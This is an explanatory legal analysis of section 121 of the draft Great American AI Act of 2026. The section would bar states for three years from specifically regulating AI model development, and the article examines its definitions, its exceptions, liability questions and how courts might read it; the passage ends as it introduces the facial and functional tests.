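# The three-year preemption of state AI development laws in the Great American AI Act draft

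## Background: federal preemption and the origin of the June 2026 draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a proposed US federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it for public comment on 4 June 2026. Section 121 of the draft would bar states and cities for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development here means roughly what a company does to a model before releasing it. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud or discrimination, and regulate AI products once they are on the market. In return, the draft would put federal safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful models.

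### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It is based on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it.

*Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a statute states which state laws it displaces, as section 121 does. It is implied when a court infers Congress's intent to displace state law from the statute's structure and purpose. A court may find that federal regulation fills a whole field, as with nuclear safety. It may also find that state and federal law conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

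A federal statute with an express preemption clause can also preempt state laws by implication. In a 2000 case about automobile safety, the Supreme Court held that a federal scheme displaced injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not cover. A judge could therefore find a state law preempted, even if section 121 does not cover it, because it obstructs the federal rules elsewhere in the draft.

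Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in the field. Congress has usually done so anyway, and they argue in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that working out the federal rule often helps Congress see which state powers it needs to remove.

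How much states can still regulate depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and lets states add to it. *Preemption* (Mermin, 2009) gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which bars states from setting laxer pollution standards than the federal one but allows stricter ones, which states have adopted. A ceiling bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does. Under federal law on pesticide labels, for example, a state cannot make manufacturers print "poison" in red letters unless the federal agency already requires it. Mermin acknowledges that the name is a little misleading, because a ceiling also bars weaker state rules.

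Section 121 would act as a ceiling on rules for developing AI models. The federal safety duties in the draft apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The ban on state rules has no such threshold, so for smaller models the draft would remove state development rules without putting any federal safety duty in their place.

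The usual argument for a ceiling is that a company selling nationwide should not have to follow a patchwork of fifty different laws. The counterargument is that states can serve as laboratories, an idea Justice Louis Brandeis set out in a 1932 dissent: one state can try a rule while the others watch, without risk to the rest of the country. Mermin also reports that, according to skeptics, businesses often complain of a patchwork when only one or two states have acted.

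### Why the states wrote most of the rules

American AI law is mostly state law. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, New York University's Center on Tech Policy counted 107 laws directly about AI that 41 states passed in 2024. Most were narrow. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Many of the remaining laws set up study bodies or funded research, and hardly regulated anyone.

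States regulate AI partly because it is often used in activities they already govern, such as policing and schooling. They also hold the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, whereas Congress needs a specific constitutional basis for each law. Polarization also makes it hard for Congress to pass any bill. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that state legislators may step in when national action looks unlikely, sometimes in the hope of forcing it.

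A state law on using AI in hospitals affects hospitals in that state, but a law on how a company trains its models affects all of the company's customers, including those in other states. Colorado went furthest in 2024, with an act that imposed documentation duties and a duty of care against discrimination on developers of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then imposed safety and transparency duties on frontier developers, and by early June 2026 a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, was waiting for the governor's signature.

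The case for a federal rule is strongest for model development. Fu and Phillips-Robins see no need for sweeping preemption, but they single out model development as a national market, with huge upfront costs and a product that is much the same everywhere. They also note that the federal government is building expertise that states lack. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI and a critic of the earlier preemption attempts, also thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development.

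### The 2025 moratorium and the defense bill

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws covered much more than model development. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how supporters in the Senate then renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", exempted generally applicable laws (those that do not single out AI), cut the term to five years and tied it to federal broadband grants. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from the bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection.

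Bullock objected that the moratorium blocked a broad range of state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Congress has deregulated an industry and kept the states out before. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut federal regulation of the same things, but it left alone state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses. The AI moratorium was closer to a ban on state laws about airplanes. Bullock also doubts that anyone can determine the right division of regulatory authority so early in AI's development. Cities were the first to regulate electric power, states took over from 1907, and Congress did not take over regulation of interstate wholesale sales until 1935, half a century after electricity first reached American homes.

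The idea of preemption came back within months. By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the annual defense bill, according to a report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass, so a provision that would fail alone can survive inside it. Congress passed the bill without the preemption provision.

The budget procedure used in 2025 required only a simple majority in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so supporters would have needed seven Democrats. Bullock predicted in November 2025 that any new moratorium would have to be combined with real federal AI policy, and the June 2026 draft closely fits that prediction.

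### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. An executive order instructs federal agencies but is not a statute, and a president generally cannot use one to cancel a state law. A president can, however, direct agencies to use the powers they already have. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) examines the likely limits of each power, based on a draft of the order that leaked in November.

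The Justice Department can sue states over their AI laws. One theory is that these laws place an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court said in a 2023 case about pork that such claims generally fail unless the state discriminates against outsiders, which the main state AI laws do not. The Commerce Department can try to hold back broadband money from states whose laws it dislikes. Bullock thought this was the most likely way to change states' behavior, since even the threat of a long delay might deter a poorer state, but was unsure it was legal. The other two agencies' options looked weaker still. The Federal Communications Commission can displace state law only where Congress has given it authority, and almost all commentators agree that it has none over AI. The Federal Trade Commission can publish a policy statement, but that alone generally does not preempt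 state law. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), also considered it far from certain that the administration's effort would succeed.

The results after six months were modest. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom reported in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by setting up a litigation task force in January. The task force's one result came in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado act on 9 April, the department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court order followed within three days. Because the state had already agreed to the pause, the case is poor evidence of whether the constitutional argument would succeed against a state that fought back. Jung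 argues that lawsuits are slow and challenge one law at a time, and that only Congress can preempt state law broadly.

The White House seems to have reached a similar view. The December order also asked for recommended legislation, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. In March 2026, the administration published a framework urging Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens".

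### The draft and its sponsors

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), spent months looking for a Democrat willing to sign a preemption bill. Trahan was not an obvious partner. In a letter to her dated 21 May 2026 (Tech Oversight, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups recalled her strong past support for their campaign against preemption and said that news of the talks left them "deeply troubled". Trahan has attributed her decision to work with Obernolte to Mythos, a model the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, whose skill at cyberattack and defense alarmed officials in both parties.

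The text they released two weeks after that letter runs to 269 pages in four titles. Title I covers the governance of frontier AI and contains section 121, which takes up less than three pages. Title II covers the workforce, Title III cybersecurity, and Title IV research, development and international cooperation. Much of the text came from earlier legislation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a dozen earlier bipartisan bills that the sponsors incorporated.

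Three members from each party put their names to the release. Besides Obernolte and Trahan, they were Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. Obernolte and Trahan, the two sponsors, sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much technology law, but IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that neither holds a leadership post there. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* expected the bill to have difficulty passing both chambers and noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

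A discussion draft has no legal force. The sponsors had not introduced this one in the House, and its bill number, committee and statement of purpose were still blank. In an interview for Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), Trahan called it "an opening bid, not a final answer". The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), said the aim was to collect comments from experts, affected groups and the public before introducing the bill.

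### The case for one national rule

The sponsors set out their reasons in a joint op-ed for Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They credit California, New York and Illinois with "serious work", but argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty, and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". They also say a single standard would spare developers from navigating dozens of legal regimes. Houchin warned in the press release that a patchwork of state laws would leave the United States behind China.

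The zip-code argument is a good reason for a federal rule, but a floor would answer it just as well, since every American would get the core protections and California could still require more. To justify a ceiling, the sponsors need to argue that differing state laws burden companies, and in June 2026 there was little evidence of conflicting rules for frontier developers. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical, and parts of the draft copy California's almost word for word. The better argument is probably about timing. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that the best time for Congress to preempt seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply and before they are deeply entrenched. On that view, Congress should act before a full patchwork develops, though in September 2025 they judged that conflict over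 model development remained "plausible, but unrealized".

Both sponsors compromised. Obernolte, who a year earlier had backed a moratorium with essentially nothing to replace the state laws, accepted binding federal duties on frontier developers, including outside audits, and a narrower preemption clause that expires after three years. Trahan accepted that states would lose their power over model development during those years. "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," Trahan told Hendrix, adding that preemption without a meaningful federal standard would be a moratorium. Trahan insisted in the negotiations that states keep full authority over how companies deploy AI and how people use it, in hiring, housing, health care and credit.

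That bargain depends on distinguishing the development of a model from the deployment of a product built on it. Trahan conceded in the same interview that drawing a clean line between them is "genuinely difficult to do in legislative text", and asked critics to point out where the wording fails.

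## What the clause forbids: state rules on developing AI models

The ban is a single sentence in section 121, followed by three exceptions, an expiry date and three definitions. It binds every state and "political subdivision" of a state, including counties and cities. It covers rules written by state agencies as well as statutes, because it applies to a "law or regulation". Bullock, for example, lists some of California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making among the measures that the clause would almost certainly displace.

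A state may not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" such a law. A legislature could not pass a new one, an existing one such as California's SB 53 would lose its effect, and officials could not enforce one that the legislature had not repealed. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the 2025 moratorium restricted only enforcement, so legislatures could have kept passing laws and waited for it to end. Read literally, section 121 would stop a state from passing a development law in 2027 even if the law took effect only after the clause had expired.

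The ban covers only laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Lawyers disagree about how directly a law must address development to count as "specifically regulating" it. The findings at the top of section 121 instead say "specifically targeting", and so does the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The difference could matter, since a law can regulate an activity without aiming at it. The terms "development" and "artificial intelligence model" are clearer because the draft defines both.

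### Any AI model, of any size

Obernolte and Trahan define an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that determine a mathematical function from inputs to predictions, if a machine learning process calculated those values from training data. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The definition sets no minimum size and lists no purposes, so a spam filter or a bank's credit-scoring model qualifies if machine learning produced it. Software that follows rules a programmer wrote by hand does not qualify.

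The definition also leaves out everything around the weights, such as the screen a customer sees or the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, draw the boundary in nearly the same place. They define a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture (the arrangement of computations that use the parameters), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. They searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which explained a model only by its relation to a system. The draft defines a model without referring to a system, but neither section 101, which holds the draft's general definitions, nor section 121 defines an AI system, although one of the exceptions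 depends on the term.

Bullock calls the definition of development "quite broad" and the preemption as a whole "sweeping". Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, calls the preemption extremely narrow and attributes the disagreement to the word "model", which Bullock often omits. It estimates that companies release dozens of significant frontier models a year but build hundreds of thousands of AI systems, probably millions. The correction is fair, because a ban on state rules for AI development would cover far more than a ban on state rules for AI *model* development. But counting only frontier models makes the clause look narrower than it is, since it covers models of every size and, under the definition of a developer, every company that fine-tunes one.

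The text of the clause does not limit it to frontier models, and DLA Piper reads it as covering any AI model. Some summaries, such as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, instead describe the clause as preempting state laws on frontier models.

The draft's federal duties cover only frontier models and also depend on revenue. Sections 111 and 112 apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue the year before, and the heaviest duties, to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors, start at $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state frontier laws have no $50 million floor for their basic duties. Under the draft, a start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money before its revenue passed $50 million would therefore escape both the state duties and the federal ones. For smaller models, the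 closest thing to a federal rule in Title I is a pilot program to design a voluntary documentation template, with entries such as the languages a model supports and its training data cutoff date.

Trahan's office presents the gap as deliberate. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) cites California's AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would instead concentrate reporting on frontier companies and spare start-ups and open-source developers. That is a reasonable argument against general paperwork for small firms, but a weaker one for barring every state rule on how companies build smaller models, including a rule aimed at one known danger, such as a small model specialized in biology.

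### What counts as development

Under section 121, a developer is someone who sets the goals of training or fine-tuning and also performs or directs the work on the model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialized dataset. A cloud company that rents out the chips for a training run does not set the goals, so it is not a developer. A company that hires a contractor to do the training is a developer, because it directs the work. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model, or "otherwise substantially modifies" its weights, becomes the developer of the resulting model.

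Development then means whatever a developer does or directs "with respect to an artificial intelligence model prior to its deployment". The definition lists three kinds of act:

- choosing the objectives of training or fine-tuning;
- training or fine-tuning the model, or otherwise substantially changing its weights;
- evaluating the model and deciding, before deployment, whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release.

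The list begins with "including", which in legal drafting usually means that the items are examples rather than a complete list. Collecting training data, for instance, is not listed, but it fits the general words because a developer does it to make a model and does it before deployment. Trahan's office seems to read the definition this way too, since it counts AB 2013 among the laws the draft would preempt.

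Deploying a model means making it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software". Any one of the three is enough, so a company deploys a model whether it publishes the weights for download or keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send the model questions online.

State laws often distinguish development from deployment differently than the draft does. Many sort companies into developers, who build AI products, and deployers, who put them to use. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a fact sheet from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also divides the industry by role. It defines the developer as the company that controls the training data and safety techniques, and the deployer as one that offers the model to users but cannot see or change the weights. Section 121 instead sorts acts by when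 they happen, so one company can do both development and deployment within a week. Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's 2024 act, puts duties on developers of automated decision tools. *Out of Control* argues that most of those companies do not train models, so much of what Colorado calls development would count as deployment under the draft.

### One model, from training to a hiring tool

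Suppose Firm A trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. Firm B buys access and turns the model into a tool that ranks job applicants.

| Step | Under section 121 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A sets the objectives and pre-trains the model (the first and largest round of training) | Development | Both acts are on the list |
| Firm A tests the model and decides to release it | Development | The evaluation and the decision come before deployment |
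| Firm A opens access through an online interface | Deployment | Customers can now use the model |
| Firm B fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions | Probably development | Firm B is the developer of the fine-tuned model |
| Firm B sells the finished tool to employers | Deployment | Employers can now use the fine-tuned model |
| Employers rank applicants with the tool | Use after deployment | The exceptions preserve state laws on use |

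A state could not require Firm A to test its model for racial bias before release, or dictate which hiring records Firm B trains on. It could still make Firm B audit its tool once it was on sale, or make employers tell applicants that software had ranked them.

Firm B's fine-tuning is only "probably" development because the text supports either reading. The fine-tuning happens before the fine-tuned model is deployed but after Firm A's model is deployed. The exceptions preserve state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model", without specifying which model. A state could argue that everything Firm B does comes after a deployment, so the state may regulate it. A court would probably reject that argument, because the sentence that makes a fine-tuner the developer of a separate model would then have almost no effect.

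European Union law treats small modifications differently. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers from the EU's guidelines on general-purpose models that the original provider stays responsible when another firm's fine-tuning does not reach a set threshold. Orrick sees a likely exception when that firm sells the modified model under its own name. Section 121 has no threshold, so an afternoon of fine-tuning makes Firm B a developer. Developer status would free part of Firm B's work from state rules, whereas provider status in Europe would bring it new duties.

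What a state could regulate would therefore depend partly on an engineering choice that applicants would never see. If Firm B left the weights of Firm A's model unchanged and wrote instructions telling the model how to rank people, it would have developed no model, and a state could regulate everything it did. If it fine-tuned the model instead, the state could not regulate its choice of training data and objectives, even if the two tools ranked applicants in much the same way.

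### Updates after release

Six months after release, Firm A trains its model further and offers the new version through the same interface. If the new version is a new model, the extra training is development and states cannot regulate it. States can regulate the training if the new version is the old model in an improved form, because the training then happens after deployment.

The definition of an AI model favors the first answer, because it makes a model a set of values, and further training produces a different set. But section 111 requires a report on any frontier model that is new "or includes a substantial modification", which implies that a modified model can still be the same model. The draft defines "substantial modification" only for frontier models, and as a significant change in how a company deploys one, which helps little in deciding how much a change in the weights matters.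 The EU guidelines settle the question for the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), they treat all of that provider's later development, before or after release, as part of one model's life cycle.

The American Action Forum points out that frontier systems keep changing after release, through fine-tuning and other updates, so it is unclear where development ends. The line is even harder to draw for a shopping site's recommendation model that retrains every night on the day's purchases. If retraining counts as development, the model's development never ends, but if development ends at release, states could regulate nearly all of its training from the second day on.

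### Use inside the company

AI companies also use models in their own work before selling them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, meaning that a model does useful work only within the organization that built it. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code. The models that staff use often have fewer safeguards than the public versions, and a model can go from experiment to everyday tool without any single moment of deployment.

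SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party, and regulate internal use separately. Among other duties, large developers must send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The draft's general definition of deployment, in section 101, also refers to a third party. Section 121 has its own definition, which omits "third party" and so does not specify to whom a model must be available.

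If employees count, Firm A deploys its model on the day its own programmers start using it. States could then regulate what happens afterwards, perhaps even the decision to release the model to the public. That would defeat much of the clause, which names the release decision as part of development. If only outsiders count, internal use comes before deployment. The general words of the definition could then cover months of ordinary work with a finished model as "development", and states could not regulate it. The second reading fits the purpose of the clause better. But courts often presume that Congress acts deliberately when it uses words in one section and omits them in another, which favors the first. The draft is also inconsistent about internal use elsewhere. Section 111 refers to "internally deployed models", although under section 101 a company deploys a model only by giving a third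 party access.

A similar omission affects outside testing. Under section 101, giving a frontier model to a third party for development or assessment is not deployment. Section 121 has no such exclusion, so when Firm A lends an unreleased model to an independent safety laboratory, it arguably makes the model "available for use" and ends the period that the clause protects. The sponsors could fix both problems by copying the missing words from section 101 into section 121, which would make it clear that states have no say over a model that a company builds, uses and never releases.

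## What the clause leaves to the states

Even if the sponsors made that change, ordinary law would still apply to a company's unreleased models. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) lists the exceptions to the ban: generally applicable state laws, common-law remedies, the authority that the draft itself gives to states, and rules on what happens at or after deployment. Only the last depends on a model's release. If a company lied to investors about an unfinished model, or a model under test damaged a hospital's computers, the state or the injured party could still go to court.

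### Laws that do not single out AI

The draft exempts state laws "of general applicability". A consumer fraud statute that bans deceptive practices in every trade and never mentions software is a clear example. If a company advertises its chatbot as safe for children when its own tests show that it isn't, the state attorney general can sue under that statute, just as they could sue a maker of car seats, even if the best evidence of the deception comes from testing before release.

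The exception hardly matters in a case like that, because a ban on false advertising does not "specifically" regulate model development in the first place. It matters more for laws that are general in some respects and specific in others, and lawyers disagree about those. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, finds very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in AI preemption. The only certainty is that a generally applicable law does not single out AI, so SB 53 probably does not qualify for the exception.

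Bullock's example of a harder case is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from unauthorized commercial use of their voices. Its text is general, since it prohibits copying a voice by any technological means, but its purpose is not, since Tennessee obviously passed it in 2024 because AI had become good at imitating singers. Other laws are general in both text and purpose but burden AI far more than other technologies. For example, an old statute might require consent before a business stores a picture of someone's face. A portrait studio can comply easily, but a company training an image model on a billion photographs perhaps cannot. Bullock found no case law that helps much with such questions, and expects different courts to reach different answers.

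Congress could reduce the uncertainty by defining the term. A model preemption statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball specifies that laws of general applicability include common law, consumer protection, civil rights, contract and criminal law. Section 121 defines three terms, and this is not one of them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan has its own list of general laws that the draft would preserve, covering civil rights, labor and workplace protections, copyright, child sexual abuse material and consumer privacy. The list appears in a set of frequently asked questions, which would not bind a court. (Copyright is an odd entry, since it is almost entirely federal law.)

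A list of subjects would not settle the hardest case, a general statute with a part about AI. California's consumer privacy act applies to businesses of every kind, but one regulation under it covers businesses that process personal information to train automated decision-making technology. Consumer privacy is on the list from Trahan's office, but even Out of Control, which criticizes Bullock, concedes that this regulation arguably governs model development. A civil rights code with a section on automated hiring raises the same problem. A court would have to decide whether to judge the statute as a whole or each provision separately.

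Judging the statute as a whole would give the exception an effect, and courts usually try to avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. But it would give states an easy way around preemption, since California could repeal SB 53 and pass it again as a chapter of its consumer protection code. A court would therefore probably judge each provision separately. That would make the exception redundant, but this is not a strong objection, because Congress often adds redundant exceptions to reassure people. On this reading, a state could keep a ban on discrimination in hiring, by software or otherwise, but not a section of the same code that dictates how developers balance their training data.

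The 2025 moratorium proposals raised similar worries about privacy law. ARI (2025) analyzed samples of state laws and concluded that the proposals' broad language put data privacy protections and rules on social media algorithms at risk. Section 121 threatens much less of this law, because it could preempt a privacy statute only where the statute regulates how companies build models. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Anthropic argues that courts should construe preemption narrowly, "with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". This rule would help Tennessee defend the ELVIS Act more than it would help California defend its regulation, which refers to training directly.

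### Negligence and product liability

The law firm McGuireWoods reads the draft as leaving state common-law remedies unchanged, and tells businesses to expect product liability and contract claims over AI much as before. Common law, which judges develop case by case without a statute, includes negligence and much of product liability. Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability holds sellers responsible for defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness.

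This exception applies to development as well as deployment. A state legislature could not forbid a developer to train a model on medical data known to be wrong, but a patient misled by the model's output could argue to a jury that training it on that data was negligent. Juries in different states could disagree about what careful training requires, so the draft leaves in place some of the variation between states that its sponsors want to end.

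The exception covers common-law remedies, but a legislature can change those remedies only by passing a statute. A statute that made AI developers liable for all harm from their models, even if they had not been careless, would be neither common law nor generally applicable. Its survival would depend on whether a court considered it a regulation of development or only a rule about who pays for harm. Section 121 could also weaken the lawsuits that remain by preempting state safety laws, because in many states a plaintiff can establish negligence by showing that the defendant broke such a law.

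The 2000 Supreme Court case on automobile safety points to another weakness. The federal statute in that case also had a clause preserving common-law liability, but the Court still barred a claim that a carmaker was negligent for leaving out an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI developer could similarly argue that a jury should not second-guess a federally licensed auditor's finding that its safeguards were adequate. The argument looks weaker here because the draft mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and submit to audits, and does not promise them a choice of safety methods.

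Section 112 of the draft also limits lawsuits directly, by making the auditors of large frontier developers immune from claims over losses caused by a model they audited. An injured person could sue the developer but not the auditor that approved its safeguards. Bullock points out that under the Illinois law, where AI companies also choose and pay their auditors, the main deterrent to hiring a lax one would be the uncertain prospect of such lawsuits. The federal draft relies instead on CAISI, which could revoke an auditor's license. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and Bullock, 2025) calls limits on ordinary tort liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust safeguards. The comments were on a California policy report, but the warning applies to the auditors' immunity too.

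### Anything upon or after deployment

The widest exception preserves every state law "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. It includes laws on the "implementation, deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI systems, products and services that incorporate a model or derive from one. Unlike the exception for general laws, it protects laws written only for AI. A state could require a chatbot to remind users that it is not human, or a hospital to have a doctor check an AI diagnosis. DLA Piper expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to be unaffected for this reason.

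The word "upon" extends the exception to the release itself, so a state could presumably require a label on a model from its first day on the market.

Bullock calls this exception "somewhat opaque". The difficulty is that state laws often combine the two stages. Future of Privacy Forum notes that many impose duties on developers and deployers together, or require risk assessments before deployment for systems that employers will later use. Suppose a state is worried about racial bias in hiring tools and considers three rules for Firm B:

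- Publish each year how often the tool recommends applicants of each race.
- Do not fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions.
- Do not sell the tool unless the company tested the fine-tuned model for bias before release.

The ban does not cover the annual report, because the report concerns a product already in use. It does cover the limit on fine-tuning. The rule about sales falls under both the exception and the ban, because selling the tool is an "offering" and testing the model before release is development. The exception should prevail wherever it applies, because its purpose is to limit the ban, but then a state could impose almost any development rule by making compliance a condition of sale. The sponsors could remove some of the doubt by adding a sentence on laws that cover both stages. Otherwise, whether the ban applies to such laws depends on how courts read "specifically regulating".

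### Powers that the draft gives to states

The remaining exception preserves the authority that the draft itself gives states, such as the power of state attorneys general to sue frontier developers that break the federal safety rules. Without this exception, a company might argue that such a suit was a state attempt to regulate development. A state law that directed or funded these suits would presumably survive as well. But states could not raise the federal standard they would be enforcing.

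### Whether lawsuits can replace statutes

How much the states would lose depends partly on whether the lawsuits the clause still allows can replace the statutes that section 121 would displace. Weil and Arnold, who wrote the liability comments in the LawAI submission, give some reason to think they can. They consider liability compatible with innovation and well suited to uncertainty, provided it has the right scope. A legislature writing a safety rule in 2026 has to guess which training methods will prove dangerous, while a court can examine what went wrong after harm occurs and decide whether the company took reasonable care. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

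But people can't sue over harm they don't know about. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applicants, let alone that it ranked women lower. States could still address this part of the problem by requiring employers to notify applicants.

Proof is harder to obtain. ARI argues that only developers have the training and development record, which is often the only evidence of what went wrong because even developers cannot fully explain a model's outputs. The advocacy group concludes that many harms to workers, children and minorities require regulation at the development stage. But courts can order a company to hand over its records, and state attorneys general can generally demand documents while investigating a suspected fraud, before they sue. McGuireWoods observes that AI has created a lot of new evidence for prosecutors, including prompts, outputs, internal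 test records and messages between employees. The bigger limitation is that a court can only order a company to produce records that exist. If a developer never tested its model for bias, it has no results to hand over, whereas a statute could have required the test.

ARI also says that victims of discrimination cannot meet the legal standard, because most AI systems are not deliberately designed to discriminate. That is a serious obstacle under laws that require proof of intent. But federal employment law has allowed claims based on discriminatory effects since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, and many state laws allow them too. The evidence for such a claim is mostly in the employer's files, which show who applied and who got the job. ARI therefore overstates its case when it says the only evidence of unequal treatment is in records that developers control. Those records matter more for explaining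 why a model discriminates and how to fix it.

A lawsuit may also be brought against a company that cannot fix the fault. McGuireWoods expects most cases to focus on the organization that used the AI tool, because its managers chose the tool and relied on its results. As ARI points out, that organization usually cannot retrain the model, but it can stop using the tool, add its own checks or switch suppliers. It can also shift part of the cost to the developer by contract, and McGuireWoods advises companies to negotiate audit rights and the allocation of risk with their suppliers. Large customers can probably get such terms, but a small business that buys a standard subscription may have little room to negotiate. If several companies contributed to a product, the plaintiff must also show which of them was responsible. The American Action Forum notes that responsibility for harm may be divided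 among the model's developer, the company that built the application and even the user.

Damages are also a poor remedy for some kinds of harm. If a pricing tool costs a million customers two dollars each, almost none will sue alone, though a class action or the attorney general might recover the money. A small developer could also cause losses far greater than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should.

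Most lawsuits also produce information only after something has gone wrong. A disclosure statute can show buyers, researchers and regulators how a company tested a product before they rely on it. For the largest frontier developers, the draft would replace state disclosure rules with federal ones. The American Action Forum expects investigators to start with the companies' own documents when harm occurs, and plaintiffs could use the published documents too. Someone injured by a smaller model would have no such federal safety reports, and might have to ask a court for test results that no AI law had required the developer to produce.

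## How courts would decide whether a law specifically regulates development

Section 121 bars state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not every state law that affects how companies build them. According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating." Judges would have to rely on its ordinary meaning, the rest of the section, and decisions about statutes with different wording.

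### Between "relating to" and "expressly regulates"

Congress has written preemption clauses both wider and narrower than this one. Clauses that displace any state law "relating to" a subject, like the one in the Airline Deregulation Act, are among the widest. Bullock explains that the same words in an AI statute would cover any state law with a "connection with" or "reference to" AI. They would cover a tax credit for firms that buy AI software, even though it regulates nobody.

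The CAN-SPAM Act, a 2003 federal law on commercial email, is much narrower. It preempts a state law only if that law "expressly regulates" such email. Bullock places "specifically regulating" between the two and considers it relatively narrow for a preemption clause.

The 2025 moratorium, as Bullock quotes it, covered laws "regulating" AI, without the word "specifically", so adding that word presumably narrows the clause. But "specifically" could mean "in so many words", which is almost the same as "expressly", or it could mean "in particular" as opposed to "incidentally". In the second sense, a law could specifically regulate model development without mentioning it. The sponsors could have copied "expressly" from the CAN-SPAM Act but did not, which slightly favors the second sense.

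A judge might also ask what the legislature was trying to do, because the phrase "specifically targeting" in the draft's findings suggests that purpose matters. There is some precedent for considering it. Bullock notes that courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to displace state laws "motivated by radiological concerns" as well as laws on building and running nuclear plants. But in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a mining company's challenge to Virginia's ban on uranium mining. The company had argued that the state's real worry was radiation from processing the ore, which federal law controls. Three of the six justices in the majority objected to investigating legislators' motives.

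### The facial and functional tests

Most of the argument is about two other tests. Under a facial test, a judge asks whether the text of the state law names and regulates the preempted subject. Under a functional test, the judge asks what the law requires companies to do in practice.

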